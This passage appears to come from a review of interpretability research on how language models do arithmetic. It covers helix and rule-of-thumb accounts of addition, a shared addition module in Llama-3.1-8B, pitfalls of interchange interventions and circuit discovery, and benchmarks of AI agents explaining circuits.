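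The rules were less consistent than the neurons. Naganna and colleagues used Nikankin and colleagues' method to sort the shared neurons, once for each form. For addition, only 53.9% matched exactly the same kinds of rule all three times, although the lists of rules mostly overlapped. Some neurons may change what they respond to, while others may be close to the 60% threshold and meet it in some forms but not others.

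Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, compared whole circuits in five models. For each task, they selected the 2.5% of connections between attention heads and MLPs with the largest estimated effect. They then measured how well these connections performed a task when all the others carried information from a different input. A score of 1 means the selected connections matched the full model's performance, and 0 means they recovered none of it.

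In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for calculations written in numerals scored 0.58 on its own task and 0.48 on the same calculations written in words. The circuit for calculations in words scored 0.51 on its own task and 0.52 on numerals. The two circuits are therefore nearly interchangeable, but the numeral circuit scored about zero at choosing between *he* and *she*.

Kisako and colleagues conclude that arithmetic and language use largely separate circuits, but the separation is clearer in one direction than the other. In Llama-3.1-8B, the four language circuits scored between 0.17 and 0.34 on calculations in numerals. One of the two best, which recognises, for example, that a rose is a flower, scored more than half as high as the arithmetic circuit. In Gemma-2-2B, no language circuit scored above 0.09 on this task. Comparing the language circuits with random sets of connections of the same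 size would show how much of these scores is due to the circuits' role in language.

Both studies make it unlikely that models keep a separate set of rules for each notation. They don't show whether models add by an algorithm or by rules of thumb, since a single version of either could work for every notation.

### How far the two accounts conflict

Real differences between models may explain part of the disagreement. The evidence for the helix is most detailed in GPT-J and weaker in Llama3.1-8B. The evidence for rules of thumb is most detailed in Llama3-8B, and the ablations had a smaller effect in GPT-J.

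The two accounts also concentrate on different stages of the calculation. In GPT-J, Nikankin and colleagues studied neurons from about layer 17 onwards. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, the helix for *a* + *b* is nearly complete by then, and the remaining layers mostly turn it into an answer. Neurons that read a helix should look like rules of thumb, because a neuron that reads the circle with period 10 will promote answers with a certain last digit, and one that reads the circle with period 100 will promote answers in a certain range.

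In Llama-3-8B, too, most of the rules concern the answer, including about 79% of those that Naganna and colleagues assigned to the shared neurons for addition written in symbols. Such rules don't explain the hardest part, which is how the model computes the answer. If a neuron is active whenever the answer ends in 5, either an earlier part of the model has already computed that digit or the neuron does so itself. Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate this step.

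Even at that step, a neuron can follow a rule of thumb and be part of an algorithm. Imagine ten neurons, one for each possible last digit *d* of the first number. Each computes

ReLU(cos(36°(*a* − *d*)) + cos(36°(*b* − *e*)))

where *e* is the digit that makes *d* + *e* end in 5. The neuron with *d* = 6 and *e* = 9 is most active when the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9, much like the feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Here is what it does alone and with the other nine:

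| Sum | The 6 + 9 neuron | Total of all ten | Total without the 6 + 9 neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 + 59 = 95 | 2.00 | 6.47 | 4.47 |
| 31 + 54 = 85 | 0.00 | 6.47 | 6.47 |
| 36 + 58 = 94 | 1.81 | 5.85 | 4.05 |
| 31 + 59 = 90 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The single neuron follows a rough rule that misses 31 + 54 and responds almost as strongly to 36 + 58 as to 36 + 59. The total of all ten neurons is 6.47 for every pair whose sum ends in 5, and it falls steadily as the last digit gets farther from 5 around the circle. Ten such groups, one for each possible last digit, would add modulo 10 without error. Yet removing the 6 + 9 neuron weakens support for 95 and leaves support for 85 unchanged. We would therefore expect this algorithm to show the kind of selective damage that Nikankin and colleagues found, too.

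An algorithm can include memorisation. The schoolbook method uses a memorised table of one-digit sums, and it counts as an algorithm because the table is complete and the method uses it in the same way for every sum.

The accounts make different predictions about how complete and regular the rules are. To test them, researchers could group neurons by the property of the answer they support, such as its last digit, and add up each group's effect on the answer scores. They could then compare pairs with the same sum, such as 36 + 59, 31 + 64 and 47 + 48. If the model uses an algorithm like the one above, each group's total should be nearly the same for all three pairs. If the rules are independent, the totals should vary from pair to pair and be lower where few rules apply, and the model should make more mistakes on those pairs.

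An interchange intervention would test the helix account more directly. While the model adds 36 and 59, researchers could take the period-2, period-5 and period-10 parts of the answer's helix and replace them with those from 12 + 21 = 33. If the model uses the algorithm, it should answer 93, because the size would stay near 95 while the last digit became 3. Success on nearly all pairs of sums would be strong evidence that the model keeps size and last digit as separate quantities and combines them in a fixed way. If the swap worked only for some combinations of digits, independent rules would be the better explanation. A test of this kind succeeded in changing 1995 to 1998, but only on a single prompt.

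## How closely does the addition module in Llama match a known design?

Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the calculation that turns the helices for two numbers into a helix for their sum. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) traced much of that calculation in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in one layer. The model also uses these neurons for questions about months, weekdays and hours. The closest known design is a residue number system, which adds each remainder separately, but the match is partial.

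### Six months after August

Feucht and colleagues found that Llama answers "What month is six months after August?" by treating August as 8, computing 6 + 8 = 14, and only later converting 14 to February. A natural hypothesis had been that it starts at August and goes halfway round a circle of twelve months, because earlier studies had found that language models arrange the months around a circle, and small networks trained on modular addition add by turning around circles.

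The model's mistakes were already evidence against rotation. If Llama added months by rotation, going forward four months would take the same turn from November as from January, so the two questions should be equally hard. But with January as 1 and December as 12, Llama was right every time when the month and the offset totalled 12 or less, and only 55% of the time when they totalled more.

To find where the model combines the two inputs, Feucht and colleagues used DAS with three variables: the starting month, the offset and the answer. For example, swapping the offset from "three months after January" into "one month after July" should give October. They trained separate directions for each variable and each task, at the last token of the question. These are the interchange intervention accuracies just before and just after the MLP in layer 18:

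| | Start, before the MLP | Offset, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

After the MLP, the score for the starting month fell by about 80 points. This MLP therefore seems to do much of the work of combining the inputs. In plain addition, DAS could not replace one number without disturbing the other.

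Probes detected the circle of months at the token for the starting month, but at the last token they detected none until layers 22–25. The probes covered only the five main directions of variation, so they could have missed a fainter circle in layer 18.

### Moving sums between questions

Patching between tasks gave stronger evidence. If the model computes 14 for both "6 + 8 =" and "six months after August", the activations that hold the answer to one question should still work when patched into the other. Feucht and colleagues replaced activations only along the directions that DAS had found for the two tasks' answers.

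Patching from 6 + 8 into any month question should produce February. At layer 18, patches like this one gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time in all three calendar tasks. On month questions, they succeeded about as often as the model answers correctly without patching.

Patching in the other direction, from "six months after August" into a sum, should produce 14. With month prompts, this worked more than 60% of the time, if we also count answers that were exactly 100 too high. It never made the model more likely to name a month. The patches also produced different numbers for totals of 3 and 15, although both mean March. These totals are the same point on a circle of twelve months, so a model that only rotated around that circle could not have supplied two different numbers.

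Llama often computes the right sum even when it names the wrong month. For "twenty months after October", the sum is 30 and the answer is June. When Feucht and colleagues patched from month questions that the model had answered wrongly, the correct sum appeared in 63% of cases. This is similar to the rate for month questions in general, so most of these mistakes probably happen when Llama converts the sum to a month. Llama answers 100% of month questions correctly when the sum is 12 or less, 68% when it is 13–24, and 31% when it is 25–36. Feucht and colleagues did not study how the conversion works.

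Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, call the module a "truly general and reliable algorithm" and argue that it is a reason to trust the model on new examples, as long as the module controls the answer. The evidence for generality is good, but a user who asks about months also depends on the conversion, which is unreliable.

### The 28 neurons

Llama's MLPs are gated, which means that each neuron multiplies two weighted sums. A neuron has three lists of weights, called gate (*g*), up (*u*) and down (*d*). If *h* is the vector entering the MLP, the neuron adds this to the residual stream:

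SiLU(*g* · *h*) × (*u* · *h*) × *d*

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products, and SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. The down weights set the direction of the neuron's output, and the rest of the formula sets its strength.

To find neurons that write to the place where the sum appears, Feucht and colleagues projected each neuron's down weights onto the 16 dimensions that DAS had found for the answer to plain addition. In a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, the projection of a random direction would be about 6% as long as the original. For 28 neurons, the projection was more than 40% as long, a threshold the researchers chose by eye. The same test picked out 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All but one of these were among the 28.

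The neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Two separate measurements support this grouping. A neuron's average activation rises and falls with one of these periods as the sum increases, and its down weights line up best with probe directions for the same period. Feucht and colleagues had found these directions by training probes to read the cosine and sine of the sum. No group has a period of 7, 12 or 24, as rotation around a circle of weekdays, months or hours would require.

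In calendar questions, many neurons receive one input through the gate and the other through the up weights. One period-5 neuron's gate responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, while its up weights respond when the offset leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. The neuron therefore responds strongly to "six hours after 15:00", whose total, 21, also leaves a remainder of 1. On its own, this neuron implements one of Nikankin and colleagues' rules of thumb, but the period-5 group as a whole covers the other combinations. By the researchers' criterion, 17 of the 28 neurons split the inputs this way in the hours task.

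The second step of the rotation method uses products such as cos(*wa*) × cos(*wb*), which a split neuron can compute directly through gating, apart from the distortion that SiLU introduces. In plain addition, however, all 28 neurons read both numbers through both sets of weights. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the two numbers are more "fused" by this point, which would also explain the numbers' low DAS scores. The model may therefore use the same neurons in somewhat different ways for sums and for calendar questions.

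In 2026, researchers disagreed about whether single neurons are usable units. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 100 neurons could control subject–verb agreement. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that most neurons have one main job, but IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought Cammarata's definition of a single meaning was too loose. The 28 neurons are a good example of Cammarata's view because each has one clear period, although tests on sums and calendar questions can't show what else these neurons respond to.

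### Removing and steering the module

Feucht and colleagues set the 28 neurons to zero, then did the reverse and set every other neuron in that MLP to zero. The rest of the model stayed intact both times. The calendar figures are for offsets of up to one full cycle:

| | Unchanged | Only the 28 kept | The 28 removed | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
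| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |

Removing 28 neurons did far more damage than removing the other 14,000 or so, which is a harder test than a comparison with 28 random neurons. But the model still got half of the hours questions right without the module, so other parts must be able to answer some of them. When only the 28 neurons were kept, most of the mistakes in addition came when both numbers were large. Feucht and colleagues think they probably missed some neurons with long periods.

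They also tried to control the answer directly. For "four months after March", where the sum is 7, they moved the activations to the positions for 6 on the circles, which should change the answer from July to June. The circles came from probes trained only on plain addition, yet on average the method worked for all three calendar tasks. This is good evidence that the tasks share a representation.

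But the researchers had to make the circles ten times their natural size. An intervention that strong can show that later layers respond to the circles, but not that the circles alone normally decide the answer. Steering also mostly worked for "seven months after January" but mostly failed for "three months after January". Because the researchers moved every circle to the position for the same number, the experiment did not test whether the model would combine the last digit of one sum with the size of another.

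When Feucht and colleagues patched from weekday questions into sums, the results were 4 too high, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. But steering worked best with Saturday as 0, and they have no good explanation for this. The two numberings agree for totals from 10 to 16. If Monday is 5, then Saturday is 10, Sunday is 11 and the next Monday is 12. The weekday steering used only periods 2, 5 and 10, so 10, 11 and 12 were equivalent to 0, 1 and 2.

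### Adding 18 and 4

For "four hours after 18:00", the module has to add 18 and 4. Each circle needs only the remainders on division by its own period:

| Period | 18 | 4 | Sum | Angle of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0° |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 7 → 2 | 144° |
| 10 | 8 | 4 | 12 → 2 | 72° |
| 20 | 18 | 4 | 22 → 2 | 36° |
| 50 | 18 | 4 | 22 | 158.4° |
| 100 | 18 | 4 | 22 | 79.2° |

Feucht and colleagues checked this against the model's activations. For each period, they drew every neuron's contribution as an arrow on the circle's plane and added the arrows together. For periods 2, 5, 10 and 20, the total pointed in about the right direction. The direction comes from the whole group of neurons, so no single neuron has to encode the answer.

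The contributions for periods 50 and 100 were close to zero. This leaves the explanation incomplete, because the totals 2, 22 and 42 have the same positions on the four remaining circles but would mean different times (02:00, 22:00 and 18:00). The model therefore needs some other information about the size of the sum. That information might come from neurons below the threshold or from other layers.

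### Comparison with a residue number system

Goodfire's summary of its own work, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, describes the circles in a footnote as something like a residue number system whose moduli may share factors. The module's addition fits this description well. For 6 + 8, it adds 0 and 0 on the period-2 circle, 1 and 3 on the period-5 circle, and 6 and 8 on the period-10 circle, where 14 becomes 4. No carry passes between the circles. One period-10 neuron responds the same way to 06:00 and 16:00, as expected if it uses only the remainder after division by 10.

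The representation is less similar to a standard residue number system, in which every combination of remainders stands for a different number. Periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 give ten million combinations, but only 100 can occur, because the remainder on division by 100 determines the others.

As in the helix account, the faster circles help tell neighbouring numbers apart. When Feucht and colleagues removed only the two period-2 neurons, the model became more likely to give a neighbour of the right answer. A residue number system with moduli 2 and 5 that lost the remainder on division by 2 would instead be unable to distinguish numbers that are five apart, such as 2 and 7.

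Small errors also have different effects. With moduli 3, 5 and 7, the number 43 has remainders 1, 3 and 1. If the last remainder changes to 2, the number becomes 58. In Llama, a small error on one circle should do less harm, because the other circles still favour the right answer. This is closer to how small networks add up scores from several frequencies.

A more direct test of the match would be to change one input's position on the period-5 circle while keeping its positions on the other circles fixed. If the module adds each remainder separately, only the period-5 position of the sum should change. The final answer would be harder to predict, because the new combination of positions might not correspond to any number.

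### Why 114 appears alongside 14

When Feucht and colleagues patched from "six months after August" into a sum, both 14 and 114 became more likely, and answers 100 too high were sometimes more likely than the correct ones. The periods could explain this. Their least common multiple is 100, so 14 and 114 fall at the same points on all six circles, just as 95 and 195 do on the helix's circles. Feucht and colleagues don't make this connection. They suggest that calendar questions never require Llama to represent the hundreds place, because the sums are small.

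Both explanations may be needed. In plain addition, where the sums went up to 200, swapping the 16 dimensions that encode the answer gave the predicted sum 96.6% of the time. In about half of random pairs, one sum is below 100 and the other is not, so if the swapped dimensions held only the six circles, which take up 12 of the 16, the model would often have got the hundreds wrong. Those dimensions must therefore also hold some signal that distinguishes 14 from 114. Calendar questions probably don't set that signal, and the circles can't replace it.

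### Similar numbers in other models

Feucht and colleagues studied only Llama-3.1-8B, and they don't assume that other models have the same module. But other models represent numbers in a similar way. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the number vectors of every language model they examined, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3. The same waves appeared in older word vectors, and even in a count of how often each number occurs in text.

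A strong wave does not mean that a model can use the remainder. Fu and colleagues prove this with an example in which a single coordinate represents each number:

*e* = *A* × (last digit) + *B* × (number of complete tens)

Suppose *A* is 1 and *B* is 0.01. Then 14 becomes 4.01 and 24 becomes 4.02, so numbers with the same last digit are close together and a linear probe can find them. If *B* is 10 instead, the coordinate is the number itself, and no linear probe can pick out all the numbers that end in 4. The period-10 wave is equally strong in both cases.

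The same thing happened in trained networks. Fu and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM on the same text and tested how well a linear probe could read the last digit from each model's number vectors. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the transformer scored 85 and the LSTM about 0, although the LSTM had the stronger wave. Circles in another model's number vectors are therefore weak evidence that the model has Llama's addition module. Even when the remainders are readable, as they were in large pretrained models, several different circuits could use them.

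The choice of base gives a more specific link to residue number systems. Fu and colleagues trained transformers on six-digit sums in three bases:

| Base | Remainders that probes could read |
|---|---|
| 10 | By 2, 5 and 10 |
| 15 | By 3, 5 and 15 |
| 16 | None of those tested |

They connect this to the Chinese remainder theorem. A base-10 digit is determined by its remainders when divided by 2 and 5, and a base-15 digit by its remainders when divided by 3 and 5. A base-16 digit can't be broken down this way, because 16 is not a product of smaller coprime factors. The last digit of a base-16 number still shows whether the number is odd, so the fact that last digits reveal remainders isn't a sufficient explanation. The probes read only the number vectors, so they don't show that the networks add the remainders separately.

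Training on long sums may lead models to represent numbers on circles, because long sums involve modular addition. When each token holds three digits, each token of the answer is the sum of two input tokens and a carry, modulo 1,000. In transformers trained on numbers of up to nine digits, probes could consistently read a number's remainders when divided by 2, 5 and 10. In those trained on three-digit sums, where the whole answer was one token, the representation varied between training runs and the probes stayed near chance.

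### One adder for several tasks

Goodfire suggests that Llama reuses its adder because a model has a limited number of parameters and training favours sharing them. Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, watched similar reuse develop in a two-layer transformer that learned to add modulo 59, with the numbers given either directly or as variables. For example, if the input has assigned 17 to *b*, the answer to *b* + 19 is 36.

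The network first learned to add plain numbers, then learned to look up variables and pass their values to the same MLP. The vector entering the MLP was nearly the same for a given sum whether the numbers came directly or through variables. Exoo and colleagues extracted the addition circuit and tested it on every pair of numbers, and it got 99.94% right. The full network got 99.4% right on pairs it had never seen together in training, in either form.

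Exoo and colleagues removed the MLP from the first layer, so the network had only one MLP that could do the addition. It could still have used different neurons for numbers and variables, but the matching input vectors are evidence against this. They analysed only one training run in detail.

Unlike Llama, this network used circles that fitted the modulus of its task. All its sums were modulo 59, so it had no ordinary addition to reuse. Feucht and colleagues studied only the finished Llama model, so their work does not show whether Llama too learned to add numbers first and later connected the months to the same neurons.

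## When does the evidence single out one circuit?

A network that passes a test for one circuit may also pass the same test for other circuits. Swapping activations can also make a network behave as if it used a carry that it never uses. Both problems limit what we can conclude from the matches described so far.

### Thousands of explanations for one sum bit

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough for them to check every possible explanation. A typical network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, the sum bit of a half adder, and looked for explanations in two ways.

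One way was to start from the network's parts and try every set of neurons and connections that linked the inputs to the output. For each set, they removed the rest of the network and kept the set if it still computed XOR perfectly. In one network, 85 of these sets, or circuits, passed. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. A reading was valid if a threshold could divide the neuron's activations into 0s and 1s that matched the gate's output. Each circuit had 536 valid readings on average, and there were 45,543 in total.

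The other way started from a logical formula for XOR and used interchange interventions to find neurons that held its intermediate values. They tried two formulas on the same network. Both reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1, and there were 159 ways to assign the formulas' values to neurons.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from the parts, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from formulas. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid assignment of a formula to neurons. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but not to one.

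The examples that Méloux and colleagues list in full show that these counts exaggerate the disagreement. One circuit from another XOR network had 24 readings. In some of them, a neuron receives the outputs of a NAND neuron, which is 1 unless both bits are 1, and a NOR neuron, which is 1 only if both bits are 0. We can read this neuron as an OR gate or as a copy of the NAND neuron. These two readings differ only when NOR is 1 and NAND is 0, which never happens. If we count readings as the same when they agree on every input the network can receive, the 24 readings reduce to six.

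The remaining six differ in where the thresholds are. For example, one first-layer neuron acts as a NAND gate at a threshold of −0.003 and as a NOR gate at 0.321. Both readings can be valid only if the neuron's activation falls in steps as the number of 1s in the input rises from 0 to 2. The neuron therefore holds the total of the two bits, much as the neurons in Primozic's adder hold a weighted total. The search covered only logic gates, so this one analogue quantity appeared in the results as two different gates.

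The formulas are also more alike than their number suggests. Méloux and colleagues tried 56 on this network, and four passed. All four compute nearly the same intermediate quantities: whether both bits are 1 and whether at least one bit is 1, or the opposites of these. They differ only in how they combine these quantities, and two of them include redundant steps.

The same reasoning would probably shrink the other counts too, but some of the ambiguity is real. In this network, two neurons could each indicate that at least one bit was 1, so no test could show that only one of them was the OR gate. It is therefore easier to establish which quantities a network computes than where it computes them.

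### Maps that do the arithmetic themselves

An interchange intervention needs a rule for translating activations into the variables of a causal model. This rule is the alignment map. In distributed alignment search (DAS), it is a rotation, but in principle it could be any function that can be reversed. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that if researchers allow every reversible function, they can match any network that performs a task to any algorithm for that task. The proof makes five assumptions:

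1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, as strings of text can.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, there are activations that lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

Different sums produce different activations, so the map can identify which numbers the network is adding. Suppose we want to show that a network is a ripple-carry adder, and we swap the carry from 31 + 44 into 27 + 15. A ripple-carry adder would now answer 32. The map can identify both sums, compute that answer, and output activations that make the later layers produce 32. The swap then succeeds because the map, rather than the network, has done the arithmetic.

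The paper also tested this in practice, using small reversible neural networks as maps. On the task of judging whether two pairs of objects both match or both differ, the most complex map reached an IIA of more than 80% on networks with random weights. Another task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". Here the maps reached 100% on language models with random weights. When a 410-million-parameter model was trained, it began to learn this task after about 3,000 steps, but the most complex map scored close to 100% from the start.

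These experiments go further than the theorem, because networks with random weights break its fifth assumption. But the maps did not always work. On the pairs task, an algorithm that first stores the identity of one object scored only about 50% with every kind of map, probably because even the most complex map was too small. On the sentence task, a map trained on one set of names scored poorly on sentences with other names, apparently because it had learned facts about particular names instead of a general way to find the variable.

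Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but reject its most pessimistic interpretation. Even a contrived map lets researchers control the network, so they are willing to say that the network implements the algorithm. But they don't think this is enough to explain how the network works, because a good explanation should also predict what the network does on new inputs. A map is more likely to do this if it resembles how the network encodes information. This is one reason to prefer linear maps, although the best restriction on maps may vary between systems.

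The obvious test for an adder is to train the map on sums with short carry chains and score it on sums with long ones. The map should still work if it captures the carry, but not if it only fits particular sums. The addition module in Llama has passed a test of this kind, since circles found using plain addition could also be used to change the model's answers about months.

### Swaps that succeed for the wrong reason

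Even with a simple linear map, a swap can succeed for the wrong reason. For example, the activations at one point in a network might have two coordinates. The first is 1 if adding the units digits produces a carry and −1 if it doesn't, but no later layer uses it, because the network gets the carry through a different path. The second is 0 for every sum, but if it were −1, later layers would lower the tens digit by 1.

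Now suppose DAS finds the direction halfway between the two coordinates, (0.71, 0.71). The base has a carry, so its activations are (1, 0), and the source has none, so its activations are (−1, 0). Swapping along this direction changes the base to (0, −1). The tens digit falls by 1, as it should when a carry disappears, even though the swap changed nothing the network normally uses to represent the carry.

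In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe this kind of effect as activating a dormant pathway. They argue that swapping along directions needs support from other evidence, not that it is useless. In the example, we could swap the first coordinate alone and see that nothing happens, or notice that no real sum produces (0, −1). But in a real network, nobody knows in advance which coordinates to separate.

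Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, found a misleading carry in Llama-3.1-8B, which gets 99.1% of two-digit sums right. Earlier work with rotations had failed to find a carry variable in this model. Sutter and colleagues used a slightly more flexible map, which rotates the activations and then stretches or skews two of the coordinates. With a rotation, a swap reads and writes along the same direction. Their map can read along one direction, *r*, and write along another, *w*:

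*h*′ = *h*_base + (*r* · (*h*_source − *h*_base)) *w*

The only condition is that *r* · *w* = 1. With this map, researchers could make the model behave as if it had a carry variable. For instance, 27 + 64 is 91, and replacing its carry of 1 with the carry of 0 from 18 + 11 should change the answer to 81.

Two further experiments suggest that the model doesn't use this "carry". Removing both coordinates lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs left it at about 99.1%. The two coordinates therefore had at most a small effect, though Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that other parts of the model might have compensated for their loss.

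In the more convincing experiment, maps were trained to make a change in the carry shift the answer by 1, by 2, and so on up to 9, instead of by 10. No adder behaves this way, yet every version succeeded at least 96.6% of the time. Because the method can make the carry shift the answer by any of these amounts, its success with 10 gives us no reason to believe that the carry is worth 10.

These results show that a high IIA from this kind of map is not evidence that Llama has a carry variable. Llama could still have one, encoded in a nonlinear way. Rotations are safer because they have less freedom, but Sutter and colleagues prove that they can have the same problem under stricter conditions.

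Researchers disagree about how often such a swap is misleading. Sutter and colleagues report that some developers of DAS replied to Makelov and colleagues that a genuine representation may lie partly along directions that later layers ignore. Finding such a direction does not by itself make an explanation wrong. Asking for an impossible effect avoids this dispute because it tests the search method without having to decide which directions are genuine.

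### Circuits that depend on the examples

Researchers often have to find which parts of the network belong to a circuit before they can test it. Most automated methods estimate how much each connection matters on each example, average these estimates over a dataset, and keep the highest-ranked connections. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) shows that this averaging can combine different procedures into what looks like one circuit.

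They gave Llama-3.1-8B a dataset that was half addition and half questions about boxes. One such question states that a key is in box D and a rose is in box C, and the model has to name what box D contains. The researchers then kept 5% of the connections and measured how well these reproduced the full model's behaviour, where 1 is a complete match and 0 is no better than a baseline with the whole circuit disabled:

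| Examples used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition circuit and the box circuit each did badly on the other's task, but the mixed dataset produced one combined circuit that did well on both. Of the combined circuit's connections, 28% were in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 2% in neither. A high score therefore does not show that a circuit carries out a single procedure.

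Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote several versions of four tasks, changing features such as the wording or the number of items, and found a separate circuit for each version. Across 136 comparisons in three models, each circuit worked on the other's version in 43 cases. Only one did in 86 cases, and neither did in 7. Only five of the comparisons were for arithmetic, all in Llama. Both circuits worked on the other's version in three of these, and only one did in the other two.

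The 7 cases are the best evidence that a model uses different procedures for one task. When only one circuit works on the other version, the model may be using the same procedure for both, with one version requiring more of it. A ripple-carry adder would give this result. In sums where nothing carries, every carry wire is 0, so a search would leave those wires out. The circuit it found would fail on sums with carries, but a circuit found on sums with carries would work on both.

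As a remedy, Rai and colleagues propose grouping examples by which connections matter for them, then finding a circuit for each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses about where the procedures differ. Addition problems can be grouped naturally by their carries: no carry, a carry that moves one column, and a carry that crosses a run of columns that total 9. If a network uses one adder throughout, the circuit for the longest carries should also work on the easier sums.

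### Networks with an answer key

Researchers can check their methods on networks whose circuits they already know. A program called Tracr makes such networks by converting a short program in RASP, a language for describing what transformers can compute, into the weights of a transformer. Lžičař's tests of random explanations also used transformers compiled from programs.

Compiled networks have unusually neat weights, so a method that works on them may fail on an ordinary network. InterpBench, a collection of test networks, is meant to avoid this problem. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) describes these networks as new transformers trained to respond to interchange interventions as the compiled ones do. Training also penalises any influence from parts outside the intended circuit. The resulting weights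 look much more like those of naturally trained networks, but each part still has a known role.

This training makes InterpBench a rather easy test for DAS, because the networks were trained to pass the kind of intervention DAS uses. Most of the circuits are also small, averaging about two components each. An answer key for addition should include at least two networks with the same accuracy, one containing a ripple-carry adder and the other a lookahead adder. If researchers could identify both without being told which was which, their methods would deserve more trust on networks without an answer key.

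A 2026 contest to build the smallest transformer that adds ten-digit numbers produced some networks that might be useful for testing when the evidence singles out one circuit. People wrote the weights of some entries by hand and trained others. At one point, the smallest handwritten entry had 36 parameters and the smallest trained one had 311. Both kinds do the same task, but only the handwritten ones come with a known procedure.

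The handwritten network needs 64-bit numbers to work, as we would expect if it adds the digits as one analogue total, since the usual 32-bit format holds only about seven decimal digits. When given 12345678900 + 1, which has eleven digits instead of ten, the trained network answers 96913456789. This failure shows that it has not learned a procedure for numbers of any length, but an adder designed for ten digits would also fail on eleven.

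### Proofs

Another way to check an explanation is to use it to prove something about the network. Gross and colleagues (2024) used explanations of small transformers to prove lower bounds on the transformers' accuracy, and Yip and colleagues (2024) applied this approach to modular addition.

The network that Nanda and colleagues trained to add modulo 113 shows how such a proof could work. According to their explanation, the score for each answer is the sum of five waves, which gives the right answer a lead of roughly 2.4 if the waves have equal amplitude. If we can show from the network's weights that every actual score differs from its predicted value by less than 1.2, then the right answer has the highest score for every pair of inputs. If we can show this for only 90% of pairs, we have proved that the network's accuracy is at least 90%.

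We can prove this network's accuracy without explaining how it works, because a computer can run all 12,769 pairs. But there are about 10²⁶ pairs of 13-digit numbers, far too many to run. A proof for a 13-digit adder would have to use some regularity in the weights, such as every column handling its carry the same way. The better we understand the regularity, the fewer cases the proof has to check separately.

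A proof that relies on a certain step is strong evidence that the weights carry out that step, because otherwise the proof would fail. It is weaker evidence that no other explanation is right. For example, the neuron that looked like both a NAND gate and a NOR gate could appear in two different valid proofs. A proof can also fail when the explanation is basically correct, because small errors in many neurons may add up to a guarantee too weak to be useful.

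It also matters whether the proof covers the network itself or, like Michaud and colleagues' proof, only a program extracted from it.

### AI agents as explainers

Testing many rival explanations takes a lot of work, and AI agents could do some of it. Khan and colleagues gave language models 84 circuits from InterpBench, with a total of 163 components, and asked them to explain each component and then the whole task. The agent observes a component, proposes what it does, and states which experimental results would support or refute the proposal. It then writes code to run the experiment and tries again if the result contradicts the proposal.

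Each component had one of five labels, such as "aggregator" for a part that combines information from several positions. The agents also had to describe components and tasks in words. Two language models graded these descriptions, and the lower grade counted:

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component labels correct | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
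| Quality of component descriptions | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Tasks identified | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The label scores overstate how well the agents did, because 44% of the components have the same label. Descriptions are a harder test, and the best agent scored 0.59 out of 1 on them. The stronger models usually proposed a hypothesis that fitted their observations. They more often failed later, when their experiments left out an important check or their code did not run.

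Khan and colleagues also tried a circuit that people had found in Llama-3-8B for adding three numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained 8 of its 10 components correctly. GPT-5.4 explained 6 correctly and 3 partly. Both worked out the main way the numbers move through Llama, and Claude also explained some components that Llama did not need.

This result is promising, but it covers only one circuit, which people had already located. The circuit's published description could also have been in the models' training data. Khan and colleagues avoided this risk in the main benchmark by using less familiar circuits. All four models are older than the strongest ones of late 2026, so the scores probably understate what agents can now do.

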